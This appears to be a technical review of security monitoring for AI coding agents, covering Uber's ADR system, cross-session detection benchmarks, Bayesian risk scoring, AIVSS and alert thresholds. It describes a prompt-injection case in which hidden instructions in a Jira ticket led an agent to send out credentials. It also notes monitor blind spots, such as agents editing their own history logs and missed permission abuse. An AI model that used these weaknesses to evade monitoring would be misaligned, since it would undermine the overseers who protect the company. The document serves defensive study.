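*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agentic AI Detection and Response, a system that Uber had run on its employees' MacBooks for more than ten months. It reached over 7,200 computers and processed more than 10,000 agent sessions a day.

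*The sensor* is a small program on each computer. Once an hour, it reads the history files of the coding tools Cursor, Cline and Claude Code. From these it reconstructs the user's requests, the agent's reasoning, and the MCP tool calls with their inputs and results. It also records which tool servers and software packages were available. A run averages about 0.2 seconds.

This gives ADR a good view of what the agent was trying to do, but an upload may have finished long before the sensor reports it. The agent may also be able to edit the history files, since they are on the employee's computer.

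The first pass uses a language model with a short prompt to screen every event for signs such as planted instructions, requests that involve credentials, permission changes, and risky combinations of ordinary steps. It closes only clearly benign cases and sends anything doubtful to the next pass.

The second pass uses another language model, which can read a tool's source code to find out what the tool actually does, consult descriptions of known attacks, and check company policy before it decides. A separate part of ADR, the Explorer, generates attacks in a sandbox before deployment and adds its findings to those descriptions.

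In daily use, ADR's most frequent true alerts concerned exposed credentials. It found hundreds of serious cases, in 26 categories, in which credentials had inadvertently left the company's network. There were too many to review by hand, and ADR often reported them only after the credentials had left. Uber therefore added a check that runs before a prompt goes to the agent and can block it. The check uses no language model and searches for text that has the format of a known credential or looks random enough to be one. Of the 212 unique strings it flagged, 206 were real credentials, a precision of 97.2%. The count doesn't include credentials that the check missed.

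Fixed rules are well suited to detecting credential leaks because many credentials have a recognisable format. The category should stay open because sending a password to an outside service without authorisation is already data exfiltration, and whoever obtains the password could go on to attempt privilege escalation, lateral movement or resource abuse.

Analysts judged that 34% of ADR's alerts correctly identified malicious activity. Another 17% were correct, but the activity was not malicious and came mostly from Uber's own security testers. The remaining 49% were false alarms, often from long sessions in which an agent analysed a large codebase. The testers' activity can look exactly like an attack, so a monitor needs information about approved tests to classify that activity as benign.

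### ADR's benchmark

Li and colleagues also built a benchmark, ADR-Bench, with 42 malicious and 260 benign tasks. It uses 133 MCP servers and averages 28.5 tool calls per task. The malicious tasks cover 17 attack techniques, and some of them only break company policy.

| Detector | Attacks found, out of 42 | False alarms, out of 260 |
|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 |
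| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 |

ADR found 67% of the attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 benign tasks, but that is a small sample compared with 10,000 sessions a day. Uber's analysts did see many false alarms, partly because ADR sends them complicated sessions that it can't resolve. On AgentDojo, which Du and colleagues also used to test RATION, ADR found all 38 attacks and raised 3 false alarms on 55 benign tasks.

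ADR detected all five attempts to bypass security controls and all four attacks that disrupted operations or exhausted resources, but only one of the five cases of permission abuse, the type closest to privilege escalation. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, though the result is consistent with how difficult it generally is to detect an agent misusing rights it already holds.

When tested without its first pass, ADR found about 80% of the attacks and raised two false alarms. The first pass had therefore been discarding real attacks, despite its instruction to forward doubtful cases. Removing it raised the cost per task by only 29%, from $0.024 to $0.031. A company that can tolerate a few more false alarms might reasonably send everything to the second pass.

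Access to the tools' source code mattered most to the second pass. Removing it lowered the share of attacks found from 67% to 57%, while removing the descriptions of known attacks lowered it to 59%. Removing the company policies made almost no difference, probably because most of the attacks were recognisable without them.

ADR is strong evidence that such a system can run at a large company. Its detection rate is less certain, because Uber's team designed both the detector and the benchmark, and nobody knows how many attacks ADR missed in real use. ADR ran on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 in these tests, and newer models may do better.

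Canale proposes a safeguard to keep a language-model stage from losing attacks. Fixed rules send the most serious alerts straight to analysts, and the model may close other alerts only when it is highly confident. In three simulated runs, the system detected 127 attacks, only 25 of which depended on the model's verdict. The model lost none of those 25, but it lost four attacks in three further runs.

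### Linking events within a session

Operations that are each permitted can together have an unauthorised result, as with the build script that gave an agent access to the production database. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), which classifies 32 families of threats to agents, includes this problem.

Uber's team tested ADR on a simulated attack of this kind. An outsider's email automatically created a ticket containing hidden instructions in Jira, a work-tracking tool. When a user's agent opened the ticket, it read local configuration files and sent credentials to an outside address. ADR flagged the planted instructions, the access to credentials and the outgoing transfer, and connected them.

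To make such connections, a monitor can look for anything that two events share, such as an account, a device, a login key, a file or a destination. Canale's system stores these as a graph and keeps a running risk for each item. When a new signal arrives, it updates the risk as follows:

new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight of the signal)

Canale's system raises an alert when an account's risk reaches 0.7. Two signals with weights of 0.4 and 0.5 reach that level together, since 1 − (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.7, but neither would alone. The formula treats the signals as independent, so a monitor that receives the same login from two logs must merge the records first, or it will count the login twice.

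Each signal also adds 40% of its weight to neighbouring items in the graph. If an agent reads a suspicious key on Dana's laptop, some of the risk reaches her account and any server where she uses it. Items with more than 150 neighbours don't pass on risk, because they would connect nearly everything.

To measure what the links contributed, Canale kept the signals the same and stopped risk from spreading along them. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, spreading risk raised the share of attacks found from 62% to 81% among those that left evidence in several layers of the system, but only from 63% to 66% among those confined to one layer.

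Zavrak's best neural network that could use links between the tool calls in a session scored 0.917, only slightly higher than the 0.896 for a network without links. In his data, the altered text was usually visible in a single call, so there was less to gain from connecting several.

Linking depends on accurate records of who owns what. Without the list of devices and their owners, one of Canale's systems raised 64% more false alarms. His simulation also recorded far more than most companies do. He also tested his systems on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which came from a single source and had no table of identities. There, the systems detected the simulated intruders only once when limited to 100 false alarms a day.

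### Linking events across sessions

An attack can also extend over several sessions. For example, an agent might list some files in one session, read a configuration file in the next, summarise it in a third and send a "report" to an outside address in a fourth. The agent normally starts each session with an empty context, and a monitor that does the same can't detect that the report contains a password from the configuration file.

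Keeping all signals for longer can increase false alarms. In Canale's system, the risk attached to an item halves every six hours, so a signal from yesterday counts for little. Raising this half-life from 1 hour to 24 increased false alarms from 9.7 to 120 a day.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) presents a benchmark for comparing ways of remembering earlier sessions. It has 54 scenarios, each with a written policy that defines what the agent may do. In 26, an attack is spread over several sessions among harmless ones. Another 14 contain only ordinary work. The last 14 are benign but resemble attacks, for example because a long series of routine approvals ends with one more request.

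The same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed the scenarios in three setups. In the first, it judged each session separately. In the second, it read the full log of a scenario at once. In the third, it read up to 50 messages that a ranking program had selected as the most unusual. A harder version of the benchmark keeps the same scenarios, but in 12 of the attacks, the model finds nothing wrong with any single session in the first setup.

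| What the model read | Attacks found, out of 26 | Attacks found in the harder version | Ordinary work flagged, out of 14 | Look-alikes flagged, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| The full log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Up to 50 selected messages | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

Giving the model the full log did not prevent misses, even though no log filled more than 15% of its context window. Azarafrooz attributes the misses to dilution, meaning that a few suspicious messages influence the verdict less when hundreds of harmless ones surround them. Giving the model only selected messages shortens its input and raises the proportion of useful evidence.

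Selecting messages helps less with the attacks that most require linking evidence across sessions. Of the 12 attacks that could not be seen in any single session, the model found six with the selected messages and five with the full log, according to the lists of missed attacks. Of the other 14, it found 13 with the selected messages and eight with the full log. Selection therefore mainly helped the model notice evidence that was visible within a single session.

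These figures are rough because there are only 26 attacks, language models wrote the sessions, and all the readers used the same model with unrefined prompts. Azarafrooz warns that the statistical uncertainty is larger than most of the differences between the readers. The readers saw users' messages but not operating system records, which might have shown the same file or key appearing in several sessions.

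A monitor that has those records can keep a short list of the events most likely to matter later for each agent, such as reading a key, gaining a permission, contacting a new host or copying labelled data. It can store this list for weeks while discarding most routine activity. When a new event involves a key, file or host on the list, the monitor retrieves the earlier event and reconsiders the labels on both. For example, if Dana's agent reads a key on Monday, the monitor may label the event "unknown". If the agent then uses that key on the payroll server on Friday, Monday's event becomes part of a lateral movement case.

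## Setting risk scores from attack history and organisational priorities

The risk score has to reflect the organisation's priorities as well as the evidence, because security staff can't decide from category labels alone which case to open first. A hospital may care more about a small chance that patient records have leaked than about a probable case of cryptomining, while a company that rents out computing power may reasonably put the cryptomining first.

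### Building the score

The formula is:

risk score = 100 × chance of a real threat × sum over the four categories of (probability of the category × harm of the category)

This score is an expected harm, scaled to 100. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define AI risk the same way, multiplying the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A harmless outcome adds nothing to the sum, so the monitor can account for false alarms with a single multiplication.

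*The chance of a real threat* is the share of anomalies of the same kind that analysts have reviewed and found to be threats. If they reviewed 50 and found 25 threats, the chance is 0.5. The organisation's list of past incidents can't be used to calculate this share because it contains no false alarms. Dana's upload of her test report could have scored 8 with a chance of 0.1 and a harm of 0.8.

*The probability of each category* starts from attack history. Suppose an organisation has recorded 40 incidents: 18 of exfiltration, 10 of privilege escalation, 4 of lateral movement and 8 of resource abuse. Each category's share of these incidents is its prior probability, the probability before anyone looks at the evidence in the current case.

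Shares calculated from so few incidents are unreliable. With 4 incidents out of 40, a standard 95% interval for lateral movement's share is about 4% to 23%. A category with no past incidents would have a prior of zero, and no evidence could raise its probability. The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a constant to every count. Adding 5 gives 23, 15, 9 and 13, a total of 60. The share of lateral movement rises from 10% to 15%, and that of exfiltration falls from 45% to 38%.

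Adding 5 to each count is equivalent to adding 20 invented incidents, split equally among the categories. These make up a third of the total here, but would make up less than 5% once the organisation had 400 real incidents. The constant can also depend on the data. Drew, Brautbar and colleagues at the security company CrowdStrike smooth counts of the browsers and devices that each user logs in with (*Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning*, 2026). They add a larger constant for users who often log in with a new browser or device, so an unfamiliar one looks less suspicious for those users.

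The evidence is represented by likelihoods, which are how often such evidence appears in each category of threat. Suppose the monitor finds that an agent's process kept a GPU under steady load all night with no registered job to explain it. If 80% of resource-abuse incidents leave such evidence, and 10% of incidents in each of the other categories do, the likelihoods are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Only their ratios matter, so they don't have to add up to 1, and 0.05 and 0.4 would give the same result as 0.1 and 0.8.

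The monitor uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each category given the evidence. It multiplies each category's prior by its likelihood and divides the result by the sum of the four products.

*Harm* is a number from 0 to 1 that the organisation assigns to each category. It is the only part of the formula that reflects the organisation's priorities.

### One anomaly at two organisations

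Suppose a hospital and a computing provider have the same incident history and find the same unexplained GPU load. The hospital sets the harm of exfiltration at 1.0, because it holds patient records, and the harm of resource abuse at 0.3. The provider sells GPU time, so it sets resource abuse at 0.9 and exfiltration at 0.7.

| Step | Exfiltration | Escalation | Lateral movement | Resource abuse | Total |
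|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past incidents | 18 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| After adding 5 | 23 | 15 | 9 | 13 | 60 |
| Prior (count ÷ 60) | 0.383 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.217 | 1 |
| Likelihood of the evidence | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.0383 | 0.0250 | 0.0150 | 0.1733 | 0.2517 |
| Probability (product ÷ 0.2517) | 0.152 | 0.099 | 0.060 | 0.689 | 1 |
| Hospital's harm | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | |
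| Probability × hospital's harm | 0.152 | 0.079 | 0.054 | 0.207 | 0.492 |
| Provider's harm | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | |
| Probability × provider's harm | 0.107 | 0.079 | 0.054 | 0.620 | 0.860 |

The case scores about 49 at the hospital and 86 at the provider before the discount for false alarms. Multiplying by the 0.5 chance that the threat is real reduces the scores to about 25 and 43.

The breakdown is as useful as the total. Exfiltration has a probability of only 15% but supplies 31% of the hospital's score. If staff check the network records and rule out exfiltration, the hospital's undiscounted score falls from 49 to 40. The same finding would raise the provider's score from 86 to 89, because resource abuse becomes more probable and the provider considers it worse than exfiltration.

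A 0.5 chance of a real threat is a high estimate. About a third of ADR's alerts at Uber were real threats, and the share in Drew and colleagues' live test was 13.3%. At 13.3%, this case would score about 7 at the hospital and 11 at the provider. Most scores on this scale will therefore be low, so a company has to set its alert thresholds accordingly.

### Choosing the harm values

A harm value is easier to discuss as a trade-off than as a number by itself. If exfiltration is set at 1.0 and resource abuse at 0.3, the hospital is treating one leak as about as bad as three or four cases of stolen computing time. If its managers think one leak is as bad as twenty such cases, resource abuse should be 0.05. The people who would have to deal with the damage should help set these values, because the security team may not know how badly a leak would harm the hospital.

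Each harm value should reflect how bad one incident would be if it happened. The prior already accounts for frequency, so including it in the harm value would count it twice. Someone who has dealt with a lot of cryptomining may easily make this mistake by giving it a high harm value because it happens so often.

A single value per category is also crude, because exfiltrating patient records does far more harm than exfiltrating the canteen menu. Banerjee and Raju suggest considering the type and severity of the harm, how many people and systems it could affect, and how quickly the effects could spread. The monitor can use the category's value as a default and adjust it when it has more information, such as the labels on the data or the role of the server. A hospital might use 1.0 for patient records and 0.05 for anything labelled Public.

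### Sums, maxima and running totals

The calculation above assumes that a threat belongs to exactly one category. That is reasonable for one event, but a session can contain several threats. In the session where Dana's agent took a login key, entered the payroll server and copied a file, the highest scores were 0.6 for exfiltration, 0.4 for escalation, 0.9 for lateral movement and 0.1 for resource abuse. Suppose these are well-calibrated probabilities, so that 60% of the cases that score 0.6 for exfiltration are exfiltration. They already allow for false alarms and don't have to add up to 1, so the monitor can multiply them by the harm values. With the hospital's harm values, the results are 0.60, 0.32, 0.81 and 0.03.

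| Way of combining | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, capped at 100 | 0.60 + 0.32 + 0.81 + 0.03 = 1.76 | 100 |
| Maximum | 0.81 | 81 |
| Combined as independent risks | 1 − (0.40 × 0.68 × 0.19 × 0.97) | 95 |

The *weighted sum* is the expected harm if the harms add up, but it can exceed 100, and capping it gives all the worst sessions the same score. A company can leave out the cap when sorting a queue. The *maximum* gives this session the same score it would have if the agent had logged in to the payroll server and copied nothing, so it ignores the possible theft. The *independent combination* stays below 100 and rises with every additional threat. It is Canale's formula for linked signals and has the same weakness when two scores are based on the same evidence.

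Using the maximum rating makes more sense when one serious property is enough to justify strict treatment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) does this to sort whole agents into three tiers before a company deploys them. An assessor rates the agent as low (1), medium (2) or high (3) on twelve dimensions, such as how sensitive its data is and whether its actions are reversible. An agent with eleven ratings of 1 and a single 3 averages only 1.17, but ARC puts it in the highest tier because of the 3. A group of agents that work together gets the highest tier of any member.

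Under ARC's rules, an agent's tier depends only on its highest rating, although Liu and colleagues say the average separates medium risk from low. An agent is in the medium tier if its highest rating is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, but the average can't reach 1.5 unless some rating is 2 or more. Many agents will end up in the top tier, since long-term memory alone is enough for a rating of 3. That may be acceptable for deciding which agents need a careful review, but a monitor that gave most of its cases the same top score would not help anyone choose between them.

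AURA takes the opposite approach and averages. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, score an action that an agent proposes along dimensions such as consent, privacy and reversibility, in each context that applies. A language model or a person supplies scores from 0 to 1. The total is:

γ = sum over dimensions of (dimension weight × sum over contexts of (context weight × score))

The context weights within each dimension add up to 1. Dividing γ by the sum of the dimension weights and multiplying by 100 gives a score from 0 to 100. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest, as an example, giving 50% of the total weight to dimensions that apply everywhere, 40% to those specific to a field such as medicine, and 10% to those specific to the action.

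An average can hide a serious problem, so Satta Chiris and Mishra also measure how unevenly the risk is spread. Suppose one action scores 0.25 on each of five equally weighted dimensions, while another scores 0.85 on privacy and 0.1 on the other four. Both have a normalised score of 25, low enough for automatic approval under AURA's sample thresholds. AURA's concentration measure, which is 200 times the standard deviation of the scores, is 0 for the first action and 60 for the second. In cases like the second, they recommend a targeted review of the outliers. The measure is easy to add to any weighted average, but their evidence for AURA is a worked example of a web agent that fills in sign-up forms, which doesn't show whether the scores are accurate.

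*Scores accumulated per agent* can reveal misuse that no single case would. If an agent has ten separate cases in one week, each scoring 10, combining them as independent risks gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or a score of about 65. But a running total also rises with an agent's workload, because an agent with ten times as many tasks will cause roughly ten times as many false alarms, even without any misuse. Dividing the total by the number of tasks helps, and so does giving old cases less weight over time, although reducing their weight as fast as Canale's system does would hide slow misuse. It is better to store both the case scores and the agent's total, and to use the case scores to decide what to investigate now and the total to decide which agents to review each month.

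Banerjee and Raju's CENTRY keeps a running estimate of the risk from an entire AI system. It models fast changes in behaviour separately from slow changes in the underlying risk, to distinguish a brief disturbance from a lasting problem. It also divides the risk among the system's data, hardware and models, with a separate limit for each, so low risk from the hardware can't make up for too much risk from the data. A monitor could do the same with the four threat categories, so that an agent that had never wasted computing time would get no extra allowance for suspicious uploads. Banerjee and Raju support CENTRY with mathematical guarantees and an illustrative example. The guarantees depend on assumptions, such as well-calibrated estimates, that a company would have to check.

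### Expert ranks in place of missing incidents

Many organisations have fewer than forty incidents. Drew and colleagues faced this problem when they looked for intruders who abuse CrowdStrike's own security platform, for example by logging in to a customer's account and switching off its detections. The intruders were people with accounts, not AI agents, but the scoring problem is similar because the abuse is rare and looks like ordinary administration.

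The system first discards events that an anomaly detector classifies as normal, so those events never get a score. On past data, the most unusual 20% of events included all the known abuse, but the most unusual 2.5% included only about 40% of it.

Investigators then ranked the remaining risk factors on a scale from "somewhat good" to "extremely bad". Creating a new user is slightly bad, a suspicious VPN (a service that hides a user's real network address) is very bad, and a link to a known attacker is extremely bad. For each source of data, such as network addresses or security tickets, the system computes:

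source score = base score + contribution of the worst tier present + smaller contributions of the lower tiers − contribution of the good factors

The result stays between 0 and 1. Each contribution has the form weight × (1 − e^(−αn)), where n is the number of factors in that tier and α determines how quickly the contribution levels off. With an illustrative weight of 0.6 and an α of 1, one very severe factor contributes 0.38, two contribute 0.52 and three contribute 0.57. Each additional factor of the same severity therefore adds less, and many minor factors should not outweigh a serious one.

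Drew and colleagues want every bad factor to raise the score, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. For example, the three very bad factors above contribute 0.57. Adding one extremely bad factor with a weight of 0.8 would contribute 0.8 × 0.632, or 0.51, but it would also move the other three to a lower tier. If their weight there is 0.05, they contribute only about 0.05, and the total drops to about 0.55 even though the evidence is worse. Different weights would avoid this, and anyone who adopts the formula should test for it by adding one factor at a time.

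The final score starts with a weighted sum of the anomaly score and the five source scores. The system rescales this sum so that the lowest in the data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then divides it by 1 + w × (1 − anomaly score), where w is another weight. With w at 1, a rescaled sum of 0.6 becomes 0.55 if the anomaly score is 0.9 and 0.33 if it is 0.2. The division lowers the scores of ordinary events more than those of unusual ones, but the result is no longer a probability. The rescaling also makes each score depend on the other cases in the data. If a company recalculated the lowest and highest sums every month, a score of 0.7 in May might not mean the same as 0.7 in June.

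An optimisation program chose the weights that found the most known abuse within a fixed number of flagged events.

| Measure | Scoring system | Existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Known cases found, out of 28 | 11 | 1 |
| Live alerts reviewed over five months | 173 | 1,925 |
| Real abuse among those alerts | 23 (13.3%) | 71 (3.7%) |

The paper's headline gain of 35% is in percentage points, from 4% of the 28 known cases to 39%. That comparison probably overstates the system's benefit, because Drew and colleagues had so few cases that they tuned the weights on data from the same set they used for the test, a concern they acknowledge. The live results are better evidence, and the rules' high and critical alerts had missed 19 of the 23 cases found there. But the rules found 71 cases in total, though they required many more reviews, so the results don't justify switching the rules off.

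Investigators could see which risk factors contributed to each score. When some factors kept appearing in false alarms, the team lowered their rank or removed them. This feedback is probably the most useful part of the method for a company that starts with only expert opinion, because the company can improve the ranks before it has enough incidents to calculate likelihoods.

### What an AIVSS score measures

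The best-known scoring formula for AI agents answers a different question. The Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) comes from OWASP, an open community that publishes guidance on software security. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 on March 19, 2026. It builds on CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 scale for the severity of software flaws:

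uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds up an assessor's scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for ten properties of the agent: acting without human approval, powerful tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictable behaviour, opaque decisions, lasting memory, changing identities, cooperation with other agents, and the ability to modify itself. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

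In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The flaw has a CVSS score of 2.1 and a factor sum of 6.5. With a working demonstration and no protections, the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 4.98, which raises the score to 7.1. OWASP interprets an uplift this large as a sign that the company should restrict the agent, because fixing the technical flaw would do little.

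AIVSS rates weaknesses in a system, while a runtime monitor has to rate events. The AIVSS formula doesn't take into account what the agent did today, so the assistant's weakness scores 7.1 whether or not an attack is under way, until somebody changes the assistant or reassesses it. A company can use AIVSS to decide which agents to fix or watch most closely, but not to decide whether last night's GPU load came from cryptocurrency mining.

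Multiplying a case's risk score by the agent's AIVSS score would also be a mistake. CVSS already includes the potential damage to data and systems, so the product would count harm twice. It would be sounder to group the agents by AIVSS severity and measure the share of each group's anomalies that turned out to be real threats. If badly protected agents do have more real incidents, this share will be higher for them, and the monitor can use it as the chance of a real threat.

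The formula also compresses differences in severity. OWASP's ten examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but their AIVSS scores range only from 7.1 to 10, and seven are Critical. If an agent has the maximum score on all ten properties and no protections, every flaw that attackers already exploit scores 10, however minor the flaw.

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores show which risks are worse, but not by how much. Going from 5 to 6 may not add the same harm as going from 9 to 10, so nobody should average the scores, and 9.4 and 9.7 should count as equal. The warning is sound, but it also applies to the AIVSS formula, which adds and multiplies ratings of 0, 0.5 and 1 as if they were measurements.

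A different method can produce a different order. In December 2025, OWASP asked its contributors to rank the ten risks by severity, and they put manipulation of an agent's goals among the top three. The same risk comes last under the formula. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the formula was applied to one particular scenario with mild consequences, while the contributors ranked the risk in general. But the difference shows how much a score can depend on which scenario the assessor has in mind.

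### What the incident history leaves out

An incident history contains only detected attacks. Suppose, again for illustration, that the organisation with 40 recorded incidents detects 90% of exfiltration, 50% of escalation, 20% of lateral movement and 80% of resource abuse. Dividing each count by its detection rate gives 20, 20, 20 and 10 incidents. Lateral movement would then be as common as exfiltration, and the gap between 4 and 18 recorded incidents would come entirely from the monitor's lower detection rate for lateral movement.

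With these corrected counts, and after adding 5 to each, the unexplained GPU load scores 53 at the hospital instead of 49, before the discount. The provider's score is still 86. The change is small because the evidence for resource abuse is strong. Correcting the counts matters more when the evidence fits all categories equally well, because the prior then determines where staff look. The original history gives exfiltration a probability of 38% and lateral movement 15%, while the corrected history gives both 28%.

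The error can also reinforce itself: if analysts mainly look for exfiltration because the history favours it, they will find more of it, and the next version of the history will favour it even more. One remedy is to review a random sample of low-scoring cases every month, which gives a rough idea of what the monitor misses. Another is to collect incidents from sources other than the monitor's own alerts. Drew and colleagues included cases from threat hunters and from manual investigations that had not started with an alert.

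They also included simulated attacks by CrowdStrike's own testers. Such tests are good for estimating likelihoods because they show what evidence an attack leaves behind, but they should not count towards the prior. If testers ran thirty simulated thefts and no simulated mining, counting them would make the prior reflect the testers' plans rather than what attackers do.

### Counting the history twice

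A trained classifier can cause attack history to be counted twice in the score without anyone noticing. If a company trains it on past incidents, and 38% of them were exfiltration, the classifier learns that exfiltration is common, and its output is a probability that already includes the prior. Treating that output as a likelihood and multiplying it by the prior again favours the common categories.

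Suppose a classifier was trained on incidents in the smoothed proportions above and returned the correct probabilities for the GPU case: 0.152, 0.099, 0.060 and 0.689. Multiplying them by the priors again and rescaling gives 0.242, 0.103, 0.037 and 0.618. The probability of exfiltration rises by more than half and that of lateral movement drops by more than a third, without any new evidence. The hospital's undiscounted score rises from 49 to 54.

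If the classifier's outputs are well calibrated, the simplest solution is to use them as the category probabilities and skip the prior. If the company wants to use a newer history, it can first remove the old prior by dividing each output by that category's share of the training data. Here, 0.689 ÷ 0.217 is 3.18 and 0.152 ÷ 0.383 is 0.397. Their ratio is 8, the same as that of the original likelihoods, 0.8 and 0.1. The division has to use the shares in the training data, which may differ from those in the incident history. If the developers trained the classifier on equal numbers of each category, the old prior is uniform, so the company can skip the division and multiply the outputs by the new prior directly.

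The same problem arises if the monitor adds its own verdicts to the history. If it labels a case exfiltration partly because exfiltration is common, adding that case makes exfiltration look even more common. CENTRY's design guards against this by storing its conclusions as provisional records and using them for training only after separate evidence supports them. A monitor should likewise add a case to its incident counts only after an analyst confirms it.

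### Checking whether the weights decide the ranking

The estimate that resource abuse does 0.3 times as much harm to a hospital as exfiltration is a judgement, not a measurement, and another group of managers at the same hospital might have chosen 0.2 or 0.5. To check whether such differences would change the order in which staff open cases, a company can change one value at a time and score the same cases again.

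Suppose the hospital has three open cases, again with illustrative figures. The likelihoods are in the usual order: exfiltration, escalation, lateral movement, resource abuse.

| Case | Chance of a real threat | Likelihoods | Hospital's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained GPU load | 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 24.6 |
| Upload to an unknown host | 0.3 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 27.7 |
| Logins to unfamiliar servers | 0.6 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 50.0 |

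The next table shows what happens to the scores when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | GPU load | Upload | Logins | Order of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 27.7 | 50.0 | Upload higher |
| Harm of resource abuse from 0.3 to 0.5 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 51.3 | GPU load higher |
| Harm of exfiltration from 1.0 to 0.8 | 23.1 | 23.2 | 47.9 | Practically equal |
| Harm of lateral movement from 0.9 to 0.7 | 24.0 | 27.1 | 44.2 | Upload higher |
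| Constant added to each count from 5 to 1 | 25.2 | 28.0 | 50.0 | Upload higher |
| Chance that the GPU load is a threat from 0.5 to 0.6 | 29.5 | 27.7 | 50.0 | GPU load higher |

The logins rank highest every time, so the hospital can investigate them first without agreeing on exact harm values. The smoothing constant also has little effect, so it doesn't need long discussion.

The order of the other two cases is much less certain. It reverses if the harm of resource abuse exceeds about 0.40, or if the chance that the GPU load is a real threat exceeds about 0.56. If the hospital's managers think the harm of resource abuse is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, the GPU load ranks higher in about a quarter of that range. At the computing provider, the GPU load scores 43.0 and the upload 22.3, and small changes in the harm values would not reverse that order.

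Changing one value at a time can miss the effect of changing several together, such as a lower harm value for exfiltration and a higher one for resource abuse. With more cases and more uncertain values, a program can draw all the values at random from their plausible ranges a few thousand times and count how often each case outranks another. It should vary the likelihoods and the chances of a real threat as well as the harm values, since the table shows that an error of 0.1 in one of those chances can matter as much as a disagreement about priorities.

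When two cases swap ranks as easily as the GPU load and the upload, the hospital should treat them as tied and use other criteria to decide which to look at first. If the upload is still running, for example, it makes sense to start with it, because staff may still be able to stop it.

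## Choosing alert thresholds and responses, and testing the monitor

Staff can use a ranking to choose which case to open first, but someone still has to decide how far down the list they should go and what the monitor should do before anyone has looked. Both decisions depend on how much harm a mistake would cause.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a case is a real threat. If the monitor raises an alert, there is a chance of 1 − p that the company pays for a false alarm. If it stays silent, there is a chance of p that the company pays for a missed threat. An alert is the cheaper choice when

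p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

where C_miss is the cost of a missed threat and C_false the cost of a false alarm. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a false alarm costs $20 in staff time and a missed threat costs $10,000 (both figures are illustrative). The alert threshold is then a threat probability of 20 / 10,020, or about 0.2%, so an analyst should review even some cases that are almost certainly harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a similar example, in which a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

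C_miss should include only the loss that an alert can still prevent. If the data has already left and an alert would save only $1,000 by letting staff replace the stolen passwords sooner, the threshold rises to about 2%.

The rule needs well-calibrated probabilities. If a monitor ranks cases correctly but its probabilities are wrong, a company can instead try many thresholds on past labelled cases and keep the one with the lowest total misclassification cost, as Ling and Sheng (2008) describe in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*. A company with few confirmed attacks will get a rough threshold at best.

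The risk score already includes harm, so one threshold can serve all four categories. If a harm of 1.0 stands for a loss of $100,000, Dana's test report, which scored 8, represented an expected loss of $8,000, and a $20 check would have been worthwhile on costs alone. Her company alerts only at 60. At that threshold, none of the hospital's three open cases would have triggered an alert either, since the highest scored 50. Only a shortage of reviewers could justify a threshold that high.

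### When reviewers run out of time

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) uses a rate of 12 alerts per analyst per hour. At that rate, an analyst who reviews alerts for five hours a day can handle 60. If the cost rule selects 300 cases a day, the company has to raise the threshold until only the top 60 remain.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes this as the usual way to choose a threshold, with review capacity fixing the acceptable false-alarm rate and no target for the share of alerts that are real. The cost rule is still useful because it shows what the shortage costs. If the 61st case has a 1% chance of being a $10,000 threat, leaving it unread saves $20 but has an expected loss of $100, so a company in that position should hire another analyst.

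Coarse scores can make it impossible to limit alerts to the number an analyst can review. Suppose a language model rates sessions from 1 to 10 and gives 2% of harmless ones a 10. With 10,000 sessions a day, alerting only on sessions rated 10 still produces about 200 false alarms, and the analyst has time for 60 alerts. The monitor then needs a finer score or a second check to distinguish among those sessions.

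The false-alarm budget should apply to the monitor's final decision, because false alarms from separate detectors add up. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests fraud detection for agents that spend money, reports that seven detectors, each allowed a 10% false-alarm rate, together sent 47% of cases to review. Four category detectors at 1% each would flag up to 4% of harmless sessions, which is up to 400 a day instead of 100.

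Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm in the same way. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks. A vendor that quotes a false-alarm rate per tool call should therefore also give the rate per session.

### One attack in 10,000 sessions

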